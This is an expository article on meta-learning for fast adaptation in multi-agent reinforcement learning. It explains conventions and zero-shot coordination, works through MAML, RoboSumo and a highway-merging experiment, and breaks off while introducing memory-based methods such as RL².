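# Meta-learning for fast adaptation in multi-agent settings: what transfers to new environments and partners

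## What can be new in a multi-agent task, and what adapting means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent's policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Its return is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task), with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in the same environment, where the reward one agent gets for an action depends on what the others do. Examples include robots sharing a warehouse, cars merging on a motorway, and players in a team game.

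Agents trained in this way tend to do well in the setting they were trained in and much worse when something about it changes, such as the floor plan, a teammate or the number of players. Meta-learning, often described as learning to learn, is one way researchers try to fix this. They train the agent on many related tasks so that it will need only a little experience to do well on the next one. How well this works depends on what has changed and how much experience the agent gets, and researchers use "adaptation" for quite different combinations of the two.

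### Games, equilibria and conventions

The usual formal model of a multi-agent task is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu, 2026) defines it as $(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma, \rho)$: the set of agents, the possible states, the agents' possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, a reward function for each agent, a discount factor below one that shrinks later rewards, and a distribution over starting states. The agents may share one reward function, have directly opposed ones, or anything in between.

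That list leaves out the other agents' policies, but what one agent should do depends on them. A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against given co-players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a game in which two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The game has three Nash equilibria: both agents choose A, both choose B, or each tosses a fair coin, which earns each agent 5 on average. Knowing all three does not help an agent that has just met its partner, because it still does not know which one the partner is playing.

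Self-play, the training of an agent with or against copies of itself, hides this difficulty. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies do equally well against an optimal opponent, and self-play has produced superhuman play in chess, Go and poker. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that games with a shared goal lack this property. Their example is a pair of robots that must swerve to avoid a collision. Through self-play, each pair settles more or less at random on always swerving left or always swerving right, so robots from different training runs crash half the time when they meet. Cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately, exposes this problem.

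A habit such as "swerve left" is a convention. Following the philosopher David Lewis, *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) defines a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. Conventions learned with one set of partners can hurt performance with new ones. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained agents with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm, and tested them in the same small kitchen of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The agents scored 18.49 with the partners they had trained with and 2.99 with ten unfamiliar ones. With the unfamiliar partners, they collided or got in each other's way at a rate of 28 per cent, 18 percentage points more than before any training.

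### The door game

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller game, where two agents choose between a left door and a right door. In each of ten rounds, they choose simultaneously and each score a point if their choices match. Each agent then sees which door the other chose.

Two agents trained together by self-play settle on one door and score 10. Suppose many pairs train separately, with about half settling on the left door and half on the right, and the designer then mixes the pairs without letting any agent change. Each new pair scores either 10 or 0, and the average is 5. Two agents tossing coins would also average 5, but they would almost never score 0.

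Suppose we replace one member of such a pair with an agent that picks a door at random in the first round and then always takes the door its partner took last. With a rigid partner, one that always uses the same door, this agent matches with probability one half in the first round and with certainty in the other nine, so it averages 9.5 matches. No agent that doesn't know its partner in advance can average more, because nothing distinguishes the doors before the first round. The habit of following the partner carries over from one rigid partner to the next, but the choice of a particular door does not.

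In some games, partners can coordinate without first observing each other. Treutlein and colleagues discuss a game with ten levers, where two players earn a reward only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Two players who each pick at random among the nine will match one time in nine. Two players who both reason that the odd lever is the only one they can single out will get 0.9 every time. The door game has no odd door, so its players have to adapt to each other.

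It also shows why a rising team score is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything that transfers. Luo and Li compare four pairings: the agent before and after training, each with its partner before and after training. Suppose both agents in the door game start by choosing by coin toss, with a score of 5, and train together until they score 10. The trained agent still scores 5 with the untrained partner, and so does the untrained agent with the trained partner, so the five-point gain appears only when both trained agents play together. Luo and Li also tested a simulated navigation task, where agents steer to assigned goals. With one learning method, the team's return rose by 1.07 over a short training run, while the trained agent's return with its partner as it was before the run fell by 0.12.

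Shih and colleagues separate what an agent learns about a game's rules from what it learns about its partner's conventions. In their game, two players must pull the same one of four levers, and the situation varies from round to round. In one situation only one lever gives a reward, so any sensible partner will pull it, and an agent that has learned this has learned a rule of the game. In another situation two levers give equal rewards, and which of them a partner prefers is a convention. The agent can still use the rule with a new partner. If the rewards change only in the first situation, the same two partners can keep using the lever they had agreed on in the second.

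### Two loops

Meta-learning turns the copying agent's advantage into something a designer can train for. It runs one learning process inside another. The inner loop adapts a policy to one task, using experience of that task. The outer loop adjusts whatever the inner loop starts from, or the way it learns, so that the score after adaptation goes up on average over many tasks. Yan and colleagues write the quantity that the outer loop should raise, for agent $i$, as

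$$\Psi_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\big[\,J_{i,\mathcal{M}}\big(U_{\mathcal{M}}(\theta)\big)\,\big].$$

$\theta$ is the parameters (the adjustable numbers in the neural networks) of all the agents' policies before adaptation. $\mathcal{M}$ is one task, and $p(\mathcal{M})$ is the distribution from which tasks are drawn. $U_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the inner loop, which takes the starting policies and returns policies adapted to $\mathcal{M}$. $J_{i,\mathcal{M}}$ is agent $i$'s expected return in that task, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks. Each agent has its own score after adaptation, $\Psi_i$, so choosing the starting policies is itself a game. Yan and colleagues call a set of starting policies a meta-Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own $\Psi_i$ by changing only its own starting policy. With a single task and an inner loop that leaves the policies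 unchanged, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The formula leaves open how much experience the inner loop gets and whether mistakes made along the way count. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for a single adapting agent that settles both:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}_{K:H}}G(\tau)\;\Big|\;f_\theta,\mathcal{M}\Big]\Big].$$

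The agent spends $H$ episodes in each task, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the data from all of them. The function $f_\theta$ is again the inner loop, which turns the data gathered so far into a policy, and $\theta$ now stands for whatever the outer loop can adjust in it. $G(\tau)$ is the discounted return of one episode $\tau$. The sum starts at episode $K$, so the first $K$ episodes are practice and their returns don't count. Other agents are part of the task, so drawing a task also draws the co-players.

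For the door game, let each round be an episode, so that $H=10$, and let the task distribution be half partners that always go left and half partners that always go right. With $K=0$, every round counts and copying scores 9.5 on average. With $K=1$, the first round doesn't count and copying scores 9 out of 9. In richer games, the agent should also behave differently during the rounds that don't count, because a failed gamble there doesn't lower its score.

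The inner loop can take several forms, such as a few steps of further training or a memory of recent play, and the outer loop works the same way for each. The outer loop also has drawbacks. Beck and colleagues note that meta-learning needs far more data in advance than ordinary training, and that a learning procedure fitted to the training tasks may do less well on others.

### Zero-shot, few-shot, fine-tuning and multi-task training

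Multi-task training also uses many tasks, but it has no inner loop. It raises the average of $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\theta)$, the score of one policy as it stands. In the door game, a policy without memory that goes left with some fixed probability averages 5 over the two kinds of partner, whatever that probability is, so multi-task training has nothing to improve. If the policy has a memory and is rewarded for its total over all ten rounds, training with the same partners will teach it to copy its partner. This training rewards adaptation, so "meta-training" is a better name for it. Beck and colleagues use "multi-task" more narrowly, for agents that receive a description of the task they are in. Such an agent would score 10, half a point more than the 9.5 scored by an agent that has to find out which kind of partner it has.

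Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained policy on one new task. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot cook that learns in one kitchen and then continues its training in a customer's. Its training in the first kitchen does not prepare it to learn in the second. Meta-training on many kitchens optimises for learning in a new one, so it can also teach the robot what to look for when it arrives.

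Zero-shot and few-shot describe how an agent is tested, not how it was trained. A zero-shot test gives the agent no prior experience of the new task, and a few-shot test gives it a small, stated amount. In the procedure that Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) describe in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the tester takes tasks that were not used in training, freezes everything the outer loop has learned, lets only the inner loop run for $K$ shots, and then measures performance. A shot may be a labelled picture in image recognition and is usually an episode in reinforcement learning, so the label is ambiguous when episodes are long. If the ten rounds of the door game are one episode, the copying agent's 9.5 is a zero-shot result, although the agent spent the first round finding out about its partner. If every round is an episode, the same agent scores 0.5 per round zero-shot and 1 per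 round after one shot. Treutlein and colleagues use the first reading for zero-shot coordination, the problem of playing well with strangers. They score a single episode and expect good agents to form conventions during it.

*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale, sorting results by what the tester allows: reuse with fixed parameters and no data from the new task, conditioning on what the agent observes during play, further training, and training from scratch. The copying agent belongs in the second group because its behaviour changes but its parameters do not. Training from scratch is a useful comparison, but it doesn't show that the old policy could adapt.

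### Five things that can be new

A task in the full sense is a Markov game plus the co-players' policies, and any part of it can change. The table below shows the copying agent's average score over ten rounds of the door game, calculated directly, when one thing changes at a time. Partners are rigid unless noted otherwise.

| What is new | What changes formally | Example | Copying agent's average |
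|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Starting states, sometimes transitions | The doors stand elsewhere in the room | 9.5 |
| Co-players | The other agents' policies | The partner changes doors every round | 0.5 |
| Team size | The set of agents | There are two partners, and all three agents must match | 4.75 |
| Payoffs or rules | Rewards or transitions | Different doors score, matching doors do not | 0.5 |
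| Whole domain | Everything, including states and actions | A card game replaces the doors | Not defined |

The first row assumes that the agent can still find the doors and see which one its partner takes. In the third row, the two partners disagree half the time, and the agent cannot score in those rounds. An agent with a different habit, keeping its door after a point and changing it after a miss, would also get 9.5 in the original game, so the two agents would look equally adaptable there. Under the reversed payoffs it would still get 9.5, against 0.5 for the copier, but with the alternating partner it would do as badly as the copier. An outer loop that samples only rigid partners and the original payoffs cannot favor either habit, since both already reach the maximum.

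Claims about "new tasks" also need to be sorted by what is new. For Shih and colleagues, a new task has new rewards but the same states, actions and transitions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task distribution that varies only the starting states, which is enough to describe a kitchen with its counters moved. A method's success on one kind of new task is not evidence that it will succeed on the other.

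Zhang and colleagues also ran the cleanest available experiment on this question. Their task is nearly the door game with walking added: two agents on a grid must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. They tested every combination of familiar and unfamiliar goal positions and partners. Every method did well when both were familiar. Agents trained by plain self-play failed when the goals moved, as did agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which prepares one agent against a population of separately trained partners on a fixed layout. Self-play across many generated layouts coped with moved goals, but its score dropped with an unfamiliar partner. When both goals and partner were new, it scored about half as much as the researchers' own method, which had varied both in training. The environment is tiny and the researchers were testing their own method, but only the last comparison depends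 on that method.

The kinds of newness are not wholly independent either. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in Overcooked in which self-play on many different kitchens also improved cooperation with unfamiliar human partners. Variety of one kind can evidently help with another, but whether it does in a given game has to be measured.

Results for the first two rows of the table are harder to apply to the last three. Albrecht and colleagues note that researchers usually assume the number of agents is fixed and known to all the agents. A network built for two players may have no input for a third, so a change in team size can stop a policy from running at all. Hu and colleagues add that a method that handles larger teams may still need every agent to have the same role, and that a policy that tolerates noise may fail when the payoffs or a partner's conventions change.

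As for whole domains, Beck and colleagues note that the tasks in a meta-training distribution usually share their states and actions and often differ in only a few parameters of the rewards or dynamics. In 2023, they judged that fast adaptation had succeeded mainly on such narrow distributions. They cite a comparison on visually complex tasks, such as Atari games, in which meta-learned agents did no better than agents pre-trained on multiple tasks.

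## Adapting by a few gradient steps from a learned starting point

One simple inner loop is a very short run of ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent plays a few episodes of the new task and takes one or more gradient steps, which are small changes to its parameters in the direction that most improves its score. A run this short works only from a good starting point, which the outer loop searches for.

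Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced this method, usually called MAML, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Hoppmann and Scholz consider it the first landmark among meta-learners that adapt by gradient steps. It is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent, whether the model labels pictures or chooses actions.

### The two updates

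Let $L_{\mathcal{M}}(\theta)$ be the loss on task $\mathcal{M}$, a number that training should lower. In reinforcement learning it is the expected return with a minus sign. The inner update takes one step from the shared starting point $\theta$:

$$\theta'_{\mathcal{M}}=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\mathcal{M}}(\theta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each parameter. The outer update draws a batch of tasks and moves the starting point so that the loss after the inner step goes down:

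$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\sum_{\mathcal{M}}\nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal{M}}(\theta'_{\mathcal{M}}).$$

The loss in this formula belongs to the adapted parameters, but the outer loop can change only the starting point. The chain rule connects the two:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathcal{M}}(\theta'_{\mathcal{M}})=\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2L_{\mathcal{M}}(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_{\mathcal{M}}(\theta'_{\mathcal{M}}).$$

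The last factor is the slope at the adapted point. In the bracket, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2L_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as $\theta$ moves. The bracket is needed because changing the starting point also changes the step.

An agent that doesn't know the rules of its environment has to estimate these slopes from play. It plays $K$ episodes with $\theta$, then updates to $\theta'_{\mathcal{M}}$ by making the actions that preceded high reward more likely, a method called policy gradient. It then plays new episodes with $\theta'_{\mathcal{M}}$ for the outer loop. Each further inner step also needs new episodes.

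The second derivatives take a lot of computation, so the first-order shortcut drops them by replacing the whole bracket with $I$. In a test on recognising new kinds of picture from one example each, Finn and colleagues measured 48.07 per cent accuracy with the shortcut and 48.70 per cent without it. With five examples each, accuracy was 63.15 per cent with the shortcut and 63.11 per cent without it. The shortcut made the network computation about 33 per cent faster. They suggest that accuracy changed little partly because the common type of network they used is almost linear over short distances, so its second derivatives are close to zero.

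### Two tasks and one parameter

A toy problem shows how the outer loop sets the starting point. One task has the loss $x^2$, which is lowest at 0. The other has the loss $4(x-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10 and curves four times as sharply. The inner loop takes one gradient step with a step size of 0.1.

Training on both tasks without an inner loop minimises $x^2+4(x-10)^2$. The slope, $2x+8(x-10)$, is zero at $x=8$, so plain averaging starts there. On the first task the slope at 8 is 16, and the step moves $x$ to 6.4, with a loss of 40.96. On the second the slope is −16, and the step moves $x$ to 9.6, with a loss of 0.64. The total loss after adaptation is 41.6.

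From any starting point, the step covers 20 per cent of the distance to the first task's best value and 80 per cent of the distance to the second's. The total loss after the step is therefore $0.64x^2+0.16(x-10)^2$, which is lowest at $x=2$. The first-order shortcut uses only the slopes at the adapted points, $1.6x$ and $1.6(x-10)$, which cancel at $x=5$.

| Method | Starting point | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
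|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 8 | 80 | 41.6 |
| First-order MAML | 5 | 125 | 20 |
| MAML | 2 | 260 | 12.8 |

MAML starts near the solution to the task where one gradient step achieves little, and relies on the step to adapt to the other task. As a result, its loss before the step is more than three times that of plain averaging. The first-order shortcut gets most of MAML's gain, but it gives up more than it did on the image tasks because the curvature is large here.

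*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) derives the general rule for such problems. Plain averaging weights each task's best value by the task's curvature $c$, which is 2 and 8 in the example. With plenty of data for the inner step, MAML weights it by $c(1-\alpha c)^2$, which gives 1.28 and 0.32. When the curvatures are equal, as with losses $x^2$ and $(x-10)^2$, each method weights the tasks equally and starts at 5, so MAML gains nothing from its extra computation.

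For MAML to gain much over plain averaging, the tasks must differ in curvature, and the solutions of the hard tasks must also lie close together and far from the centre of the easy tasks' solutions. Collins and colleagues, who show this, call a task hard if gradient descent solves it slowly. Under those conditions, the error left by plain averaging is about $1+R^2/r_H$ times the error left by MAML, where $R$ is the distance between the centres of the hard and easy solutions and $r_H$ is the spread of the hard solutions. They tested this on handwritten characters, with hard tasks that required telling apart five characters of one alphabet. MAML reached 81.2 per cent accuracy on new hard tasks when these came from several alphabets, and 95.4 per cent when training and testing each used a single alphabet. The network trained without an inner loop stayed near 45 per cent in both cases. In a second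 test, on photographs, most of MAML's advantage on hard tasks vanished when only one training task in a hundred was hard.

MAML's advantage over plain averaging also shrinks as the inner loop gets longer. After ten steps in the toy problem, the total loss is 0.05 from MAML's starting point and 0.74 from plain averaging's, and either is low enough for many purposes.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Meta Representations for Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt agents to new team sizes with another first-order rule, borrowed from the Reptile algorithm. The rule runs several ordinary training steps on each game, then moves the starting point part of the way towards where those steps ended. In the toy problem, the rule with a single inner step is plain averaging and gives a starting point of 8. With more inner steps, the starting point moves towards 5.

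### From curves to policies

Unlike with these curves, plain averaging does not favour any starting point in the door game for an agent without memory, since every fixed probability $p$ of going left scores the same over the two kinds of partner. But the slope of the score in $p$ is 1 with a partner that always goes left and −1 with one that always goes right. If the agent can take one exact gradient step of size 0.5, then starting from $p=0.5$ it reaches 1 or 0, whichever matches its partner, and scores in every round. Starting from $p=1$, the kind of habit that self-play leaves behind, it reaches only 0.5 when the partner goes right, and its average over both partners is 0.75. The outer loop will therefore favour the agent that starts at $p=0.5$, although that agent scores no better before it adapts.

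Finn and colleagues found something similar with a simulated four-legged robot and a two-legged "cheetah" that had to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. Starting from MAML's learned parameters, the robots ran well after two or three gradient steps, each based on 20 or 40 episodes. A single policy pre-trained on all the tasks adapted far more slowly, and in some cases did worse than a random start.

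Gradient steps in reinforcement learning are also noisy, because the agent estimates each one from a limited number of episodes. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which several agents share a learned starting point and then each pursue their own goal, without playing a game with each other. On three goals that were not in training, a step estimated from 20 episodes was too noisy to help, but one estimated from 200 improved the return. Agents trained from scratch needed roughly 2,000 episodes to match what the starting point achieved with no adaptation. Much of the benefit was therefore zero-shot.

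### Sumo robots against improving opponents

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues extended MAML to competing agents in 2017, the year it appeared, in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*. They built RoboSumo, a simulated ring in which two many-legged robots try to push each other out or make the other's body touch the ground. The robots have three body types, Ant, Bug and Spider. The same two robots meet for many rounds, and each may change its policy between rounds.

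For a robot, an opponent that keeps learning is a task that keeps changing. Al-Shedivat and colleagues treated each version of the opponent as a separate task and trained on pairs of consecutive versions. The agent plays version $i$, takes three gradient steps, and is then evaluated against version $i+1$. The outer loop thus optimizes these steps to prepare the agent for the next opponent, and it also learns the step sizes. Every adaptation starts from the same $\theta$, because training tended to diverge when each update continued from the previous one.

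In the main test, the agent faced successive saved versions of an opponent from its self-play training, starting with version 700. The opponent had trained for 90 episodes between versions, while the agent got three episodes per round. In most cases, the meta-learned agents raised their win rate within about 100 episodes, while the comparison agents often got worse as the opponent improved. When a round had more than 50 episodes, an agent that continued its ordinary training learned to compete with these opponents. The meta-learned agent performed about the same however many episodes it got, because it always adapted by taking three gradient steps from the same starting point.

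A companion experiment, in which two legs of a single six-legged robot lost power over seven episodes, showed the same pattern as the table above. The meta-learned policy was worse than the others in the first episode and much better by the sixth and seventh.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also set 105 trained agents against each other in 1,000 matches and rated their skill. Agents whose networks had memory did best overall, and among agents with the same body and type of network, those with meta-learned adaptation rated higher. The researchers then made ten copies of each agent, 1,050 in all, and repeatedly removed losers and duplicated winners. Meta-learners dominated the population within ten generations.

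The new opponents had the same three bodies as the training opponents and had learned in the same way, so the result covers only new opponents similar to those in training. The agents also needed frequent rewards at test time, such as for moving towards the opponent, and Al-Shedivat and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to work from wins and losses alone. Computing second derivatives slowed their training about tenfold. In the main test, the opponent's changes were prerecorded, so the agent could not influence them. The later algorithm Meta-MAPG removes this restriction.

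### When every agent updates at once

Two learning agents can undo each other's progress even if they share the same reward. Suppose one agent in the door game goes left with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, so they match 48 per cent of the time. Each then takes a gradient step of size 1 based on the other's current probability. If only one agent took this step, they would match 52 per cent of the time. When both do, they swap probabilities, still match 48 per cent of the time, and swap back at the next step.

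Smaller steps fix this case, but not the competitive game in which one agent scores for matching and the other for not matching. The only equilibrium of that game is for both agents to choose by tossing a fair coin. Each simultaneous step of size $\eta$ multiplies their squared distance from this equilibrium by $1+4\eta^2$, so they spiral away from it however small the steps are.

A single learner descends one loss function, but the combined steps of several learners need not follow the slope of any function, and the usual convergence arguments then fail (*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, 2019) gives counterexamples in a standard class of control problems, where policy gradient need not converge to an equilibrium even when it starts nearby. In simulation the players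 cycled, and their average behaviour over time wasn't an equilibrium either. Agents may also settle at a stable point that is not a Nash equilibrium (*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, 2018).

Convergence results are better when learning starts close to certain equilibria, as *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) shows for general stochastic games. In Markov potential games, they are better from any start. These games have a single function $\Phi$, the potential, such that whenever one agent changes its policy, its own return changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. If all agents share one reward, $\Phi$ is the shared return. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that agents learning independently from samples reach an approximate equilibrium in such games. In the analysis of *Gradient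 play in stochastic games* (2021), the number of iterations needed grows in proportion to the number of agents, not exponentially. Equilibria in which every agent randomises are saddle points of the potential, so two door-game agents that start near coin-tossing, with a slight common lean toward one door, will drift to that door if their steps are small. Both proofs cover policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state, but not neural networks.

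### How much similar games help

MAML differentiates through the inner loop, so problems in the inner loop carry over to the outer loop. Mao, Qiu and colleagues (*Multi-Agent Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) proved the first results for Markov games on when learning from earlier games speeds up learning in later ones. Their games share the same agents, states and actions but differ in rewards and transitions. The learners play $K$ games in sequence and carry something over from each.

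Their strongest results are for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Learning each game from scratch takes on the order of $H^5/\varepsilon$ steps, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $\varepsilon$ is how far from equilibrium the players may remain. Mao and colleagues instead start each game from the average of the best policies found in earlier games. The average number of steps per game is then, apart from logarithmic factors,

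$$\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\Delta}{K}+\frac{A+B+H^2}{\sqrt{K}}\right).$$

$A$ and $B$ are the two players' numbers of actions, and $\Delta$ is the sum of how far each game's best policies lie from the average over all games. After many games the second fraction becomes small, and the saving depends on whether $\Delta/K$ is much smaller than $H^2$, which may not be true if the games have very different solutions.

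For Markov potential games, similarity is measured by how much the potential changes from one game to the next. Let $\Phi_{\max}$ be the largest value the potential can take, $\Delta_\Phi$ the sum of the largest changes between consecutive games, and $K$ the number of games. The bound on the average number of steps per game is proportional to $(\Phi_{\max}+\Delta_\Phi)/K$, compared with $\Phi_{\max}$ when each game is learned separately. By this bound, ten games with identical potentials would take a tenth as many steps per game. The method starts each game with the final policies from the previous one, so it is sequential fine-tuning, with no outer loop that rewards adaptability.

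For games with arbitrary rewards, Mao and colleagues prove a speed-up only in converging to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and none gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Mao and colleagues assume throughout that agents know exactly what each possible action would have earned, though they expect standard techniques to extend the results to learning from samples.

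They do analyze MAML itself, but only in Markov potential games. Gradient ascent on the potential after adaptation reaches a point where the slope is as close to zero as desired, and they prove the smoothness that earlier analyses had assumed. Such a point need not be the best starting point, or even a good one. Their main simulations used ten tiny games with two players, two states and two actions each, made by randomly changing the rewards of one base game. Meta-learning needed far fewer iterations than learning each game separately.

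When games have several equilibria, how similar two games are can depend on which equilibria are compared. *Meta-Learning in Games* (2022), an earlier study that proved such speed-ups for games without changing states, gives an example of two games that share one equilibrium and differ in others. The distance between the games is zero if one compares the shared equilibrium and clearly positive if one compares the rest. How much one game helps with the next can therefore depend on which equilibrium the players reached.

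The gain may disappear outside the family of training games. The algorithms in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) take a procedure that always reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium and learn to steer it towards Nash equilibria. They no longer converged to a Nash equilibrium on games from a different distribution.

### A game over starting points

Yan and colleagues take the outer loop's goal to be a meta-Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its own score after adaptation, $\Psi_i$, by changing only its own starting policy. Gradient methods can find only points where every agent's gradient is zero, so they looked for conditions under which these points are the same as the meta-Nash equilibria.

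They need two assumptions. The first is that each agent chooses its parameters from a closed, bounded set without gaps or dents, and that $\Psi_i$ varies smoothly. The second, gradient domination, is stronger:

$$\Psi_i(\tilde\theta_i,\theta_{-i})-\Psi_i(\theta)\;\le\;C_i\,\max_{\bar\theta_i}\,(\bar\theta_i-\theta_i)^\top\nabla_{\theta_i}\Psi_i(\theta).$$

The left side is what agent $i$ would gain by switching to the starting policy $\tilde\theta_i$ while the others, written $-i$, keep theirs. The right side is a constant times the largest improvement predicted by the local slope. If any switch would help, the predicted improvement must therefore be positive, so no agent can get stuck at a policy that is only locally optimal. Under both assumptions, a set of starting policies is a meta-Nash equilibrium exactly when the local slope predicts no improvement for any agent.

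*Gradient play in stochastic games* establishes a property of this kind for ordinary games. Yan and colleagues assume it for the game after adaptation, but the inner loop can break it. When the step size times the downward curvature of the return is exactly one, a small change in the starting point doesn't change the adapted policy, so the slope of the score after adaptation is zero even if the adapted policy is poor. The neural networks in their experiment have unbounded parameters, so the first assumption doesn't cover them either.

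There is a second route for Markov potential games. Yan and colleagues prove that if every task is such a game, and each agent adapts without regard to the others' policies, then the game over starting policies also has a potential, $\Gamma$, which is the average potential after adaptation. Under the first assumption, the starting policies that maximise $\Gamma$ are a meta-Nash equilibrium, and one can train all the agents by maximising this single function, as in ordinary MAML.

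Their algorithm ascends $\Gamma$, but its inner step violates the condition because agent $i$ follows the gradient of its own return, which depends on the other agents' policies. Agent 1's starting policy therefore affects how agent 2 adapts, and agent 1 may prefer a starting policy that steers agent 2's adaptation to its own benefit. $\Gamma$ may not reflect that gain, because the potential tracks an agent's return only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. This problem disappears when all agents share one reward, since every $\Psi_i$ then equals $\Gamma$. In other potential games, the maximum of $\Gamma$ may not be a meta-Nash equilibrium, and Yan and colleagues offer experiments but no proof for this coupled case.

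### Merging onto a highway

The experiment simulates a forced merge with nine vehicles. One comes from the on-ramp, and the other eight are the nearest four ahead of it and four behind it in the lane it has to join. Each vehicle chooses its acceleration every half second for 30 seconds. Its reward goes down when it departs from 15 metres per second, accelerates hard, closes in quickly on a vehicle in its lane, or is due at the merging point at nearly the same time as a vehicle from the other lane. Tasks differ only in how much weight each of the eight surrounding vehicles gives to keeping its speed, and a large weight makes a driver aggressive.

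All nine vehicles share one neural network, which receives the vehicle's number as an input. Training ran for 1,500 rounds of 16 tasks each, with one inner step and the first-order shortcut. In each of the three tasks that Yan and colleagues examined closely, the merging vehicle slowed down, let the aggressive drivers pass, and joined the lane in front of the first cautious driver, or behind the last driver when all four were aggressive. After about ten gradient steps, the meta-learned policy matched the "oracle", a policy already at equilibrium for that task.

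They also compared the adapted policies in 5,000 scenarios, made up of 50 random tasks with 100 random starting positions each.

| | Oracle | Meta-learned, adapted | Pre-trained, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a collision | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Mean smallest gap (m) | 14.95 | 14.98 | 13.18 |
| Mean speed of merging vehicle (m/s) | 11.77 | 12.20 | 11.49 |
| Mean acceleration, ignoring sign (m/s²) | 0.459 | 0.591 | 0.642 |
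| Mean jerk, ignoring sign (m/s³) | 0.245 | 0.642 | 0.117 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as roughness. The meta-learned policy had more than five times the jerk of the pre-trained one, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it may sacrifice comfort for its other advantages. The collision result is less certain than it looks. If both policies had the same true collision rate and the scenarios were independent, one policy would have all six collisions about one time in 32. The scenarios also share 50 tasks, so the six collisions could come from only a few tasks.

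The choice of baseline matters more. The pre-trained policy was an equilibrium of one other task, with a different mix of drivers. The comparison shows that a starting point trained on many mixes adapts faster than one trained on a single different mix, but a policy trained on all the mixes without an inner loop might have done as well. This is worth checking because MAML's advantage in the toy problem depends entirely on the tasks differing in difficulty.

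The test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar drivers. All nine vehicles ran the same network and adapted together, so the merging vehicle never met a driver that had been trained separately. The inner step also follows the gradient of the task's potential, which includes every driver's speed weight. On a real road, the merging car would not have access to those weights, and the other drivers would not take gradient steps alongside it.

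## Adapting from the memory of recent play

The copying agent in the door game adapts by remembering which door its partner took last, so it needs no gradient step. A neural network with a memory can learn strategies like this in training and then use them on new tasks or with new co-players.

### Learning with fixed weights

The standard method is RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, the year in which Wang and colleagues published much the same idea. Hoppmann and Scholz treat it as the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next:

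$$h_t=g_\theta(h_{t-1},\,o_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t).$$

At step $t$ the network computes a new hidden state from its previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the current observation $o_t$, and its last action and reward, then uses the new hidden state to choose an action. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed during play. The outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. It draws a task, lets the agent play for a while, adjusts $\theta$ to raise the total reward over that whole period, and clears the hidden state before the next task. Because the same weights must do well on every task, a network that uses its hidden state to infer the task will score higher. Updating the hidden state is therefore the inner loop.

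A transformer also adapts from recent play, by reading a stored window of past steps and learning which ones matter. Language models adapt the same way when they pick up a pattern from their prompt.

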